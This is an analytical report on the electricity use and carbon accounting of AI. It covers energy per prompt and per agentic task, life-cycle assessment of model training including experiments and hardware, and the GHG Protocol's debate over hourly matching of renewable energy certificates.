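An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each action based on the results of the last one. Programmers now use agents to write and fix software, and several groups measured the agents' electricity use in 2026.

Based on the per-token figures in *Long Live the Librarian!*, a single step in which the model goes back over 20,000 stored tokens, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 300 uses 348 joules, or about 0.1 Wh. The stored text takes 27 joules, the new text 31 and the writing 290. If the server had not stored the earlier text, reading it all again would raise the total to about 930 joules. Systems that divide the work among several agents lose some of this saving. The study traced their extra output to each new sub-agent searching for the same files again.

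*AgentStop* (2026) covers agents that run on a person's own computer. A coding agent could need 50 to 60 calls to the model and eight to ten minutes to work on one problem from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software. A failed attempt used 3.0 Wh on average, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed attempt to answer a question by searching the web. The energy used in failed attempts should be counted, because a programmer wants a repaired program. If half of all attempts fail and each uses 3 Wh, one repair takes 6 Wh on average. A solved problem would be a much better functional unit than a prompt, although someone has to check that the solution works.

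Using more agents usually takes more electricity. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares setups with no agent, one, two or several across 15 combinations of programming task and hardware. The setup with no agent used the least energy in 11 combinations, one agent in three, two agents in one and several agents in none.

The figures in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, are much higher. The report puts a simple text answer from a medium-sized model at 0.05 Wh of GPU energy, the same model with reasoning at 7.6 Wh, and an agentic task with reasoning at 50 Wh. The agentic task thus takes a thousand times as much energy as the simple answer, which is consistent with the report's statement that video, reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text.

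The IEA estimated the 50 Wh by assuming four to six calls to the model and scaling up AI Energy Score results by the number of tokens. It describes the figure as indicative of the order of magnitude. The 0.05 Wh figure is also questionable. It is for a version of Llama 70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained, but the same leaderboard gives 1.72 Wh for Llama 3 70B, which has the same size and design. The two tests probably differed in their settings or in the length of the answers. If a plain answer took 1.72 Wh, reasoning would multiply the energy by about four instead of 150, and the agentic task would take 29 times as much energy as the plain answer.

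The table brings the main figures together. Their boundaries differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Service | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | Servers, idle machines and overhead |
| Same, narrower method | 0.10 | Accelerators at the most efficient sites |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 | Not stated |
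| Chat answer, open models (Chung and colleagues) | 0.05 | GPUs |
| Reasoned answer, open models (Chung and colleagues) | 1.28 | GPUs |
| One short video (Chung and colleagues) | 7–322 | GPUs |
| Failed coding attempt (*AgentStop*) | 3.0 | Agent on a consumer device |
| Agentic task with reasoning (IEA) | 50 | GPUs, estimated |

### Twenty questions or one task

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot twenty text questions in a day, each using as much as Google's median prompt, and a colleague gives an agent one task that takes a thousand times as much as one of those prompts:

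20 × 0.24 Wh = 4.8 Wh

1 × 1,000 × 0.24 Wh = 240 Wh

One person's single task uses as much electricity as another person's twenty daily questions would in 50 days. If we counted only prompts, the person asking questions would appear to use more, with twenty prompts a day to the other's one.

A thousand is the top of the plausible range for most agentic work. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Hannah Ritchie doubles the IEA's 50 Wh to allow for the rest of the data centre. At 100 Wh, the task uses as much energy as about 21 days of questions at twenty a day. At 3 Wh, the amount a small model used on a personal computer, it uses less than one day's questions. Ritchie also considers a heavy user who gives agents four tasks an hour for six hours a day. At 100 Wh each, these tasks use 2.4 kWh a day, about a fifth of Poland's daily electricity use per person. Agents are a noticeable part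 of such a user's electricity use, while a hundred ordinary questions a day would barely change the bill.

### How fast the figures change

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Elsworth and colleagues report a steeper fall at Google, where the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. This implies that the median prompt used almost 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier.

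Better chips can explain only a small part of the 33-fold fall. The IEA puts the improvement in performance per watt at 30–40% a year, and in the Michigan tests the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the older H100 for language models at the same speed. Most of the saving has to come from software, for instance smaller models that do the work of larger ones. Google's method also counts it as a saving when the day's median prompt moves to a lighter model, even if the answer is worse. Part of the fall could therefore come from a change in the product. Settling this would require a measure of answer quality for both dates, which the paper does not give.

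Any figure for energy per prompt goes out of date quickly and can become too high or too low. The same short answer takes less energy every year, but a company can also switch its chatbot to a model that uses more energy because it reasons for longer by default. Whether using less energy per task reduces total electricity use depends on how many more tasks people then ask for.

### Ten searches and a bottle of water

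The claim that an AI answer uses as much energy as ten web searches rests on two old figures. Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT prompt uses about 3 Wh, based on assumptions about the model, the length of a typical prompt and the A100, an earlier accelerator. The figure for a Google search, about 0.3 Wh, dates from 2009. As The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* points out, Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is roughly the energy used by one search at that time.

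For a plain text answer, the claim is about ten times too high if the 2009 figure for a search still holds. It probably doesn't, since Google has had many years to improve its machines and now puts AI-written summaries above many results. The old ratio is more accurate for reasoned answers. The Michigan average of 1.28 Wh, multiplied by Google's factor of 1.72 to include the rest of the data centre, comes to 2.2 Wh, or about seven searches at the 2009 rate.

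Estimates of the water used per answer also vary widely. Xataka On's *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT's Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible* cites a University of California finding that GPT-4 uses 519 millilitres to write a 100-word email. Elsworth and colleagues summarise an academic estimate that the older GPT-3 uses half a litre for 10 to 50 answers, so quoting that estimate as a half-litre bottle per answer overstates it at least tenfold. Google reports 0.26 millilitres for its median prompt, and Altman's figure for ChatGPT converts to 0.32 millilitres. At Google's rate, a half-litre bottle covers about 1,900 prompts.

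Part of that gap arises because Google counts only the water its data centres consume, while some other estimates add the water that power stations use. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, 519 millilitres would correspond to roughly 450 Wh, far more than any measurement of a short text answer. A task that takes a thousand times as much energy as the median prompt would consume about a quarter of a litre.

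## Counting a model's whole life

When companies report the energy used to produce one answer, they usually leave out the energy used to train the model and make the chips. To include these, an assessor adds up everything that went into the model and divides the total among its answers. Life cycle assessment is a procedure for this. ISO 14040 sets out its four steps, ISO 14044 gives the detailed requirements, and Fernandez and colleagues apply both standards to machine learning.

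The assessor begins with the goal and scope, choosing a functional unit and drawing the system boundary. A developer might choose a family of trained models as the unit, while a customer comparing two chatbots would prefer a batch of answers. The assessor then compiles an inventory of the physical quantities that cross the boundary, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity and kilograms of metal. In the impact assessment, the assessor converts each quantity into an effect, such as global warming, ozone depletion or harm to health. Carbon intensity is one of the conversion factors, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a standard set for many other effects. The last step is interpretation, in which the assessor identifies the stage that contributes most and tests how far the result depends on missing data and uncertain assumptions.

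*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a small example from France, covers one campaign of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The inventory includes 574,564 hours of H100 accelerator use on a public supercomputer. Including a share of the emissions from making the hardware, each hour comes to about 37 grams of CO2e, and the campaign to 21.1 tonnes. This result is for a whole campaign, so it isn't directly comparable with a figure per answer.

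### What 61 studies cover

*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviews 61 studies of AI's environmental impact from 2019 to 2025. It divides a model's life into eight stages and counts the studies that analyse each one. Many studies cover more than one stage.

| Stage | What it includes | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | Mining, chip fabrication, server assembly | 20 |
| Infrastructure construction | Data centres, cooling, networks | 25 |
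| Dataset creation | Collecting, filtering and generating training data | 5 |
| Experimentation | Trial runs before the final one | 8 |
| Training | The final run | 31 |
| Post-training adaptation | Fine-tuning, compressing the model | 0 |
| Deployment and inference | Answering requests | 36 |
| End of life | Reuse, recycling, disposal | 8 |

Most of the 25 studies of infrastructure only multiply the computers' electricity use by a PUE and ignore the cement and steel in the building.

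The zero is for work such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Some of the 61 studies mention this work in passing or count it as part of "training", but none treats it as a separate stage. One round of fine-tuning often uses a small fraction of the energy of pre-training. But according to the review, thousands of organisations adapting the same popular model could together use as much energy as its pre-training did.

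### One answer's share

Fernandez and colleagues combine the stages in a formula for the cost of one functional unit. The cost can be in energy, carbon or any other impact. For a single answer, it is:

cost per answer = inference + (hardware time used ÷ hardware lifespan) × cost of making the hardware + (experimentation + training) ÷ lifetime number of answers

Suppose a developer uses 100 GWh to create a model, close to the 107 GWh estimated above for a run of 10^26 operations. If the model answers 100 billion prompts before the developer retires it, each answer's share of the development energy is 1 Wh, about four times what Google's median prompt uses. If it answers a trillion, the share falls to 0.1 Wh. A service that handles 2.5 billion prompts a day would reach 100 billion in 40 days and a trillion in 400.

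The hardware term is usually smaller. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) assume in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that making an H100 and its share of a server emits 463 kilograms of CO2e. Spread over four years, that is 13 grams an hour. An answer that occupies the chip for one second would account for less than 4 milligrams, compared with about 130 milligrams from 0.3 Wh of electricity at the world's average carbon intensity.

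Training accounts for a larger share of a model's lifetime emissions as inference becomes more efficient. Morrison, Na and colleagues simulated the use of OLMo 2 7B, a model they had helped to develop. When requests arrived at one per second, the model would have to answer about a billion of them before its use emitted as much as its training. When all the requests arrived at once and the server could fill its batches, the number rose to 21 billion.

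Counting only the energy used for inference would leave out a large share of the total, even at the largest companies, where inference dominates. Fernandez and colleagues cite inference as 70% of AI power at Meta and 60% at Google, which leaves 30% and 40% for everything else. The case for counting only inference is weaker still for a research laboratory whose models few people use.

The formula is simple, but an assessor must choose what to put into it. In July 2026, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues identified three such choices in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*: which activities count as training, what unit of service to divide by, and how many units the model will deliver in its lifetime. They work at Amazon, which rents computing to other companies and so has an interest in how its customers count carbon emissions.

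### Do failed runs count?

Bashir and colleagues illustrate the first choice with BLOOM, an open language model trained in France. The electricity that the GPUs used for computing in the final training run produced 24.7 tonnes of CO2e. Including idle servers and shared infrastructure raises the total to 39.3 tonnes, and including hardware manufacturing raises it to 50.5. The rest of the project, including failed runs and tests, brings it to 123.8 tonnes, five times the lowest figure.

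ISO 14044 lets an assessor leave out a process only if its contribution is negligible, usually below about 1%. Experiments far exceed that threshold in every project that has published its records. The most detailed records come from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that develops the OLMo models.

Morrison, Na and colleagues estimated that an early series of these models emitted 493 tonnes. The final runs accounted for 312 tonnes, development for 159 and hardware for 22. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, did the same for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They measured the GPUs' power more than once a second, multiplied it by 1.74 to allow for the other equipment, and applied a PUE of 1.2. They estimated that the project used 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes.

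| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 2,757 |
| Generating training data with other models | 675 |
| Share of hardware manufacture | 172 |

The final runs, which are all that most developers report, produced less than a sixth of the total.

The Olmo 3 total is more than eight times the earlier one, partly because the earlier study counted only the GPUs' electricity and the building's overhead. If the factor of 1.74 were applied to the earlier total as well, the Olmo 3 total would be about five times as large.

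In the earlier result, development emitted half as much as the final runs, so it made up about a third of the total. Morrison, Smith and Strubell misread this result when they report that development's share of computing rose from about 50% to 82%. Bashir and colleagues also misread it, putting the final runs at half of the project. Measured in GPU-hours, development's earlier share was 41%, so it has doubled to 82%.

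The share rose because training now has more stages, and developers experiment with each one. In pre-training, the large final runs took almost a third of the GPU-hours. In every later stage, experiments took more than 90%, as developers tested data mixtures, reward systems and other settings.

The study also fills part of the gap that *From Cradle to Cloud* found in post-training. The institute released one version of Olmo 3 that answers directly and another that reasons first. At 32 billion parameters, the additional training for the reasoning version used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as for the direct version. Most of this energy went into reinforcement learning, during which the model wrote practice solutions averaging more than 10,000 tokens each. Training the base model that both versions share used far more, 1,515 MWh.

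Other projects also did most of their computing outside the final runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open Swiss model, lists about 2 million GPU-hours logged for the main runs and 9 million allocated to the whole project. Bashir and colleagues attribute only 4% of the emissions from Moshi, a speech model by the French laboratory Kyutai, to its final run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, the study of that project, also counted early experiments, debugging and failed runs. Moshi was a new kind of model from a new laboratory, which probably explains the amount of trial and error.

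The largest companies don't publish such records. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, who estimate from financial disclosures that final training runs account for 10–23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies. If energy use is proportional to spending, a final run of 107 GWh implies a total of 465 to 1,070 GWh. Spread over a trillion prompts, that would add 0.5 to 1.1 Wh to each answer, more than the median Gemini prompt itself uses.

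That calculation probably attributes too much to one model. An experiment that fails for one model can improve the next, and a company may research ideas that it won't use for years. The experiments clearly belong in the company's total, but there is no obvious rule for dividing them among its models.

Bashir and colleagues suggest starting with what developers can already report. Developers would account for the final run using the full power of the system, a public estimate for the hardware and the local grid's average carbon intensity. They would also list what they had left out and estimate its size. Those with better records would then publish an "R&D multiplier", the GPU-hours of the whole project divided by those of the final run, which is 5.6 for Olmo 3. Publishing the multiplier separately is a sensible compromise because readers can see both totals and choose the one that suits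 their question.

### Who inherits the base model?

Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0, which took roughly 5 GWh to pre-train. The new model's main runs used 1.1 GWh, but its footprint is about 6 GWh if the earlier pre-training is included.

Accounting for emissions becomes harder when thousands of companies build on the same model. Bashir and colleagues point out that if every company using Meta's Llama 3 reports its full training emissions, the same emissions are counted thousands of times, and if no company reports them, they are missing from the accounts.

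ISO 14044 offers three ways to handle a shared process, but all are hard to apply to an open model. An assessor can divide the emissions by a physical quantity, such as each company's share of the model's use, but nobody can observe an open model's total use. Dividing by revenue would require figures that companies keep secret. The third method is to widen the boundary to include all the products that use the model, which makes little sense when they range from medical software to games.

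Bashir and colleagues list some simpler conventions without choosing among them. The original developer could report all the training emissions, and everyone else could report only the emissions from their own fine-tuning and inference. The developer could instead publish an amount of emissions per download or request, which users of the model would add to their own accounts. Or each user could report a fraction of the training emissions and explain that fraction.

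The first convention keeps the overall total right, but it makes a fine-tuned model appear to have almost no carbon footprint when a buyer compares it with one trained from scratch. Assigning a fixed amount of emissions to each download would work badly because a student may use one copy for an afternoon while a bank uses another for years. If users declare their own fractions, the fractions may not add up to one.

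Missing data would hamper any of these rules. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) includes an audit of ten releases on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Four of the five base models listed their GPU-hours, but none of the five models derived from others did. Only one of the ten gave an energy figure.

A related problem arises within a single company, because developers keep training their models after release. An assessor can treat each update as a new model, which makes the footprint per answer jump on the day of the update, or add the new emissions to the old total and recalculate the emissions per answer. Bashir and colleagues found no standard for this.

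### How many answers will it give?

When a model is released, nobody knows how much it will be used over its lifetime. Bashir and colleagues list the service lives of several models, from about 13 months for Anthropic's Claude 2 to 25 months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Software doesn't wear out, so a model's retirement depends mostly on when a better one appears. The number of answers open models produce remains unknown even after they are retired, because many of these models run on private machines.

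The unit matters too, because answers vary so much in length and difficulty. For text-only services, Bashir and colleagues recommend dividing by tokens, which companies already count for billing. For services that also handle images or sound, they recommend seconds of processor time. Processor time tracks resource use more closely, but it is harder to forecast because the company must predict how demanding requests will be as well as how many will arrive.

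One proposal is for developers to start with a cautious forecast of a model's lifetime use, based on similar models, revise it every quarter or year, and make a final correction when the model is retired. If the model is retired early, the developer spreads the remaining emissions over the answers the model actually gave. This prevents a company from understating the emissions per answer by predicting long, heavy use for every model.

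One calculation, for a model that took 45 GWh to train, shows how much a model's lifetime footprint depends on its use. The narrow boundary covers the final training run, and the wide one covers the whole project, which is about five times as large.

| Training's share of emissions, by requests per day | 10 million | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
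| Wide boundary | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Inference energy alone is thus a fair approximation of the total for a very popular chatbot if the accounting boundary is narrow, but it misses most of the total for a model with 100 million requests a day.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that two defensible reports on the same model can differ more than a hundredfold in the training emissions they assign to a request. They multiply three factors: 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the unit and 2 for the lifetime. The product ranges from 60 to 250, so it exceeds 100 across much, but not all, of the range.

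A company could avoid the forecast by dividing each year's energy for training and research by the number of answers it served that year. Corporate carbon accounts are already annual. If inference takes 60% of the energy, as in Google's older figures, the energy counted for the median Gemini prompt would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 Wh. Those figures predate Gemini and cover all of Google's machine learning, so the result is only an illustration. The method would also make each answer appear to use more energy in a year when the company trained a large model for future use.

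### Mistral's life cycle study

Commercial developers rarely publish anything as complete as the OLMo accounts. An exception is the French company Mistral AI, whose *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. Mistral commissioned the study from the consultancy Carbone 4, with support from the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The study used the average carbon intensity of local grids and included the manufacture of servers.

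Mistral AI reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2e for one of its models, but it isn't clear what this covers. The company introduces the figure as the footprint of training the model, then describes it as the footprint in January 2025 "after 18 months of usage". The model came out in July 2024, so it had been in use for only about six months by then.

News reports interpret the breakdown differently. DeepLearning.AI's *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* assigns 85.5% of the emissions to training and inference together and 11% to making, transporting and disposing of servers. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* assigns the 85.5% to training alone.

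Anyone using the formula needs to know whether the 20,400 tonnes covers only training or training plus months of use. Mistral AI also reports that generating a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams, so the total corresponds to about 18 billion answers. If the total covers only training, the model would have to give that many answers before its use emitted as much. If it already includes months of use, adding 1.14 grams per answer to a share of the total would count some inference twice.

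Mistral AI proposes that developers be required to publish the impact of training and of one additional answer, while reporting inference's share of the whole life cycle would be optional. Readers need that share to interpret the company's own total. The statement also gives no figure in kilowatt-hours, so outsiders can't separate the model's efficiency from the carbon intensity of the electricity.

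### The emissions in the hardware

Assessors estimate embodied emissions by combining models of factory processes, supplier data and hardware teardowns. According to *From Cradle to Cloud*, NVIDIA puts the emissions from making one HGX H100 board at about 1,312 kilograms of CO2e, or about 164 kilograms for each of its eight accelerators.

The 463 kilograms that Morrison, Na and colleagues assume is almost three times as much. It comes from an estimate of 3,700 kilograms for a complete eight-GPU server, including its ordinary processors, memory and case. They took this estimate from the BLOOM study because they found no figures from NVIDIA. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* also calls for more openness from NVIDIA and others in its supply chain.

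The rate of 13 grams an hour is based on a chip working around the clock for four years. If it works half the time, the rate is 26 grams per hour of use.

Google has assessed its own TPUs from raw materials to disposal. *From Cradle to Cloud* reports that the electricity used to run them is still the largest source of their greenhouse gas emissions, while manufacture and disposal account for most of the toxic effects and mineral depletion. Disposal usually adds only a few per cent to the climate impact of such hardware.

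Estimates of the embodied share vary widely. Bashir and colleagues cite research in which manufacture adds 20–30%, and they give Mistral's share as 14.5%. Mistral's figure seems to cover everything outside training and inference, including the network and users' devices, so the 11% for servers is the better figure. For Olmo 3, hardware makes up only 4%.

Much of this variation comes from the carbon intensity of the electricity. BLOOM trained on a French grid at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its final run emitted 39.3 tonnes from electricity and 11.2 from hardware, an embodied share of 22%. On the grid that supplied GPT-3's training, at 429 grams, the same electricity would have emitted 296 tonnes, and the same 11.2 tonnes from hardware would have been less than 4% of the total. Lowering the embodied emissions themselves requires other changes, such as cleaner electricity for the chip factories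 or longer use of each server.

Using a server for longer can increase emissions, because new chips need less electricity for the same work. Suppose an operator replaces a working H100 server with one that uses 35% less energy, the median saving Chung and colleagues measured for the B200. Suppose also that making the new server emits 463 kilograms per accelerator, and that it does the same work as the Brookhaven server in the first example. Emissions from making the old server have already happened, so they don't affect the decision. The electricity savings would offset the emissions from making the new server in about 54 days in Poland, but would take more than three years to do so in Norway.

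## Which power stations a company may count as its own

Moving a server from Poland to Norway cuts its emissions because different power stations supply it. A company can also leave the server in Poland, buy certificates from a wind farm, and report the wind farm's emissions instead of the Polish grid's. Under the rules in force since 2015, companies must report the emissions from their electricity by location, and also by market wherever contractual information exists (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). Location-based accounting uses the local grid's average carbon intensity, while market-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the generation a company has contracts or certificates for.

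### Certificates, contracts and the residual mix

Nobody can trace the electricity in a data centre back to one power station, because all the generators on a grid feed the same wires. Registries issue a certificate for each megawatt-hour that a wind or solar farm generates. It is called a renewable energy certificate in the United States and a guarantee of origin in Europe. The farm's owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A company that buys the certificate and cancels it in the registry may report one megawatt-hour of its own use as free of emissions, and nobody else can then use it.

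A power purchase agreement is a larger commitment. The company agrees to buy a plant's output at a set price, often for ten years or more, and usually receives the certificates as well. In a "virtual" agreement, the plant sells its electricity on its local market and the company pays or receives the difference between the market price and the agreed one, so the plant can be on a different grid from the company. Developers can borrow against a long contract to build a plant, which is much harder to do against one year's certificate sales.

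When some customers claim the clean electricity on a grid, the others have to give it up, or two customers will count the same megawatt-hour. The residual mix is the carbon intensity of the electricity that nobody has claimed. Suppose that a grid generates 9,000 GWh a year at an average of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, which emits 3.6 million tonnes, and that some customers claim 1,000 GWh of wind and solar power. The remaining 8,000 GWh carry all the emissions:

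3.6 million tonnes ÷ 8,000 GWh = 450 g per kWh

### One data centre, five totals

Suppose a data centre on this grid uses 100 GWh a year, and its owner buys certificates for 100 GWh of solar power generated in the same year. The data centre's emissions are 40,000 tonnes under the location-based method and zero under the market-based method.

Now suppose that the owner may use a certificate only for electricity consumed in the same hour as the solar generation it represents. Surplus certificates from sunny hours then can't cover consumption at night. If 60 GWh of the data centre's consumption is matched hour by hour, the owner must count the other 40 GWh at the emission rate of the residual mix, and the market-based total is 18,000 tonnes.

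Solar power alone would probably match less than 60 GWh, because a data centre also runs at night. In *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026), a Canadian group for buyers of renewable energy estimates that companies already match 40% of hours under annual accounting. At that share, the total would be 27,000 tonnes.

| Method | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
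| Location-based | 40,000 |
| Market-based, annual matching | 0 |
| Market-based, 60 GWh matched by the hour | 18,000 |
| Market-based, 40 GWh matched by the hour | 27,000 |
| Market-based, 60 GWh matched by the hour, the rest at a fossil-fuel rate of 700 g | 28,000 |

The last row applies a rule that GHG Protocol has proposed for grids with no published residual mix. The 700-gram rate is an assumption that falls between typical figures for gas and coal.

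A company that buys certificates from a solar farm and reports zero emissions from its electricity assumes that the certificates entitle it to claim the farm's low emissions, and that it doesn't matter when or where the farm generated the power. If the company also says that its purchase helped the climate, it assumes that the purchase added clean power to the grid. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence.

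### Does a purchase confer a claim?

No physical measurement can determine each customer's share of a grid's emissions, so they have to be divided by convention. Location-based accounting is one such convention, and it divides them equally per kilowatt-hour. Many companies and other respondents told GHG Protocol that the market-based method already accurately reflects what a company has bought and needs no physical link between the buyer and the power station.

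The argument works only if the other customers use the residual mix. On the example grid, they have to report 8,000 GWh at 450 grams. If they use the grid average of 400 instead, they report 3.2 million tonnes, and 400,000 tonnes that the power stations emitted appear in nobody's market-based accounts. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, notes that comprehensive residual mixes are available only for Europe, and that their absence elsewhere may lead to double counting.

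Another objection is that it is unfair for one company to take credit for electricity from a dam or a nuclear plant by buying the certificates when taxpayers or all of a utility's customers paid for the plant. GHG Protocol calls such electricity "standard supply service" and has proposed that each customer should be able to claim only a proportional share of it.

Some rule-makers do not rely on contracts. IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard written for investors, requires only the location-based figure. More than 40 jurisdictions are adopting it or have proposed to, according to GHG Protocol. A company can reasonably base a claim on a purchase where a registry prevents the same purchase from being counted twice and everyone else applies a residual mix, but few places outside Europe meet the second condition.

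### Solar power at night

Under the 2015 rules, companies should match certificates to the time of consumption as closely as possible and buy them in the market where they use the electricity. In practice, companies use certificates from any time in the same year, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. The market can be the whole European Union, or the United States and Canada together. A company can therefore cover its electricity use on a winter night with certificates for power that a distant solar farm generated in June.

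The objection to this is that scope 2 covers energy that a company both buys and uses, and physics limits which electricity it can use. A grid has to generate electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it, unless it has been stored, so nobody can use a solar farm's output before sunrise without a battery or other storage. Power also can't reach a customer from a grid with no connection, or over a line that is already full.

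Defenders of annual matching reply that hourly matching is also an approximation. Grid operators adjust power stations' output every few minutes. The proposed regions for deliverable power have fixed borders, although transmission limits change through the day. Among respondents who opposed hourly matching, 71% doubted that it would make emissions accounts meaningfully more accurate, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). Some thought that the market-based method had conceptual faults that more precise timing would not fix.

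This reply has some force if the figure is meant to record purchases, because an annual certificate records a purchase accurately. It fails if readers take the figure to be the emissions from the electricity the company used. In the worked case, counting by the hour instead of the year raises the total from zero to between 18,000 and 27,000 tonnes, and an error of a few minutes could not make that large a difference. The assumption that time and place don't matter is therefore the hardest of the three to defend.

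### Does buying certificates add clean power?

A company that buys certificates from a dam built decades ago pays the dam's owner a little more for electricity the dam would have generated anyway. This lowers the company's reported emissions without changing the grid's. A long contract that allows a developer to finance a new solar farm is more likely to lower the grid's emissions. Yet both purchases reduce the company's market-based emissions by the same amount per megawatt-hour.

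Simmons (2026) reports in *Making RECs Matter Again* that companies and other buyers redeemed a record number of international certificates in 2025. She writes for WattTime, a non-profit that promotes purchases chosen for their effect on emissions, and her article profiles Ever.green, a partner that sells certificates of that kind. The record is evidence of demand for certificates, but it doesn't establish how many new plants the purchases led to.

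The research GHG Protocol collected supports both sides. Several studies found that, where renewable power is already competitive, companies can meet annual targets without contributing meaningfully to emissions cuts. Some supporters of hourly matching cited models from Princeton University, TU Berlin and the IEA in which hourly matching makes purchases more likely to change the grid's emissions. This is because certificates on a grid full of solar panels would be cheap at midday and expensive in the evening, which would give developers a reason to build batteries or plants that run after dark. Britain's grid operator also found that hourly matching could encourage storage and flexible demand.

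Other studies found that annual purchases can sometimes cut emissions at a lower cost. Long-term virtual power purchase agreements have helped finance new wind and solar farms, including many on grids far from the buyer. A strict hourly rule would exclude a distant farm from the buyer's scope 2 figure, even if it replaced more coal than a local plant would.

Nellissery and Todea estimate that hourly matching would raise the cost of power purchase agreements by 98% to 139%, depending on the sector. They summarise this as nearly double, though the top of the range is 2.4 times the present cost. Their group represents the buyers, who would pay the increase. If higher costs drive many companies out of the market, the rule could lead to less new clean power overall, even though it improves each purchase.

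Hourly matching doesn't guarantee new supply, because a company could match every hour with certificates from an old dam. Some respondents therefore wanted to limit claims to newer plants. In Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, Gavin McCormick of WattTime instead argued for cheaper purchases chosen for their effect on emissions, wherever the plant is.

The GHG Protocol separates inventories, which divide up emissions that have happened, from project accounting, which estimates what a purchase changed by comparison with what would have happened without it. A company therefore can't use a zero in its market-based inventory to show that anyone burned less coal.

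### What GHG Protocol proposed

In October 2025, GHG Protocol published draft changes that keep both methods but tighten the rules for market-based claims. Large companies would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour and buy them from plants that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use (deliverability). For electricity without a matching certificate, companies would use the carbon intensity of the residual mix or, where none exists, of fossil-fuel generation. Companies may currently fall back on the grid average, which includes clean electricity that other customers may have claimed.

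The draft would also require companies using location-based accounting to apply the most precise carbon intensity figure for the place and time that is free, public and credible. Two neighbouring data centres with the same annual electricity use could then report different emissions if one used more of its electricity at night.

Several provisions relax the hourly rule. Smaller users could keep matching annually, with a threshold set by electricity use, company size or both. An early analysis suggested that this would exempt most companies that report to CDP, an environmental disclosure platform, although the rule would still cover the vast majority of electricity use. Companies without hourly meter data could estimate their use from a standard daily pattern or, in the simplest case, spread it evenly over the year. An even spread would be fairly accurate for a data centre with steady demand,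 but not for an office that closes at six.

A legacy clause would let companies keep counting long-term contracts they signed under the old rules. It is meant to avoid penalising companies that financed new plants in good faith. Depending on its final terms, it would also allow some mismatched claims to continue for years.

### Nearly 1,100 replies

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Of the 909 respondents who rated their support for hourly matching on a scale of one to five, 22% gave it a four or five and 70% gave it a one or two.

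| Respondents | Ratings | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academia and research | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

People chose whether to respond, so the percentages don't measure opinion among everyone the rule would affect. Companies and industry groups supplied more than half of the ratings and would bear most of the cost. Without them, support rises, but only to about 36%. Data and software providers, who were the most supportive, could sell the tools that companies would need.

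Nellissery and Todea describe Western Asia and Northern Africa as exceptions to the low support. GHG Protocol's table has four ratings from Western Asia and three from Northern Africa. Among the larger groups, support was 30% in Europe, 16% in Northern America and 15% in Eastern Asia.

Among opponents of hourly matching, 87% feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power, 86% feared an excessive administrative burden, and 84% thought it should be optional. Some pointed to countries in Africa and Asia where utilities don't provide hourly data and registries can't issue hourly certificates. Among supporters, 96% said that hourly matching would reflect the way grids operate and prevent companies from claiming, for example, to use solar power at night.

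Deliverability also had low support overall, mostly because few companies and industry groups supported it. Among non-profits, governments, academics and consultants, more respondents supported it than opposed it. Some other changes had more support, including the new definition of the residual mix and the exemptions from hourly matching. The legacy clause had nearly universal support, according to Nellissery and Todea.

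Respondents disagree about how corporate purchases help the climate. Some think rules that are simple and cheap to follow attract the most buyers and therefore the most money. Others think claims that are easy to make bring in little new investment, so the rules should reward clean power at the hours and places where it is scarce. The draft, which combined a strict rule with many exceptions, satisfied neither group.

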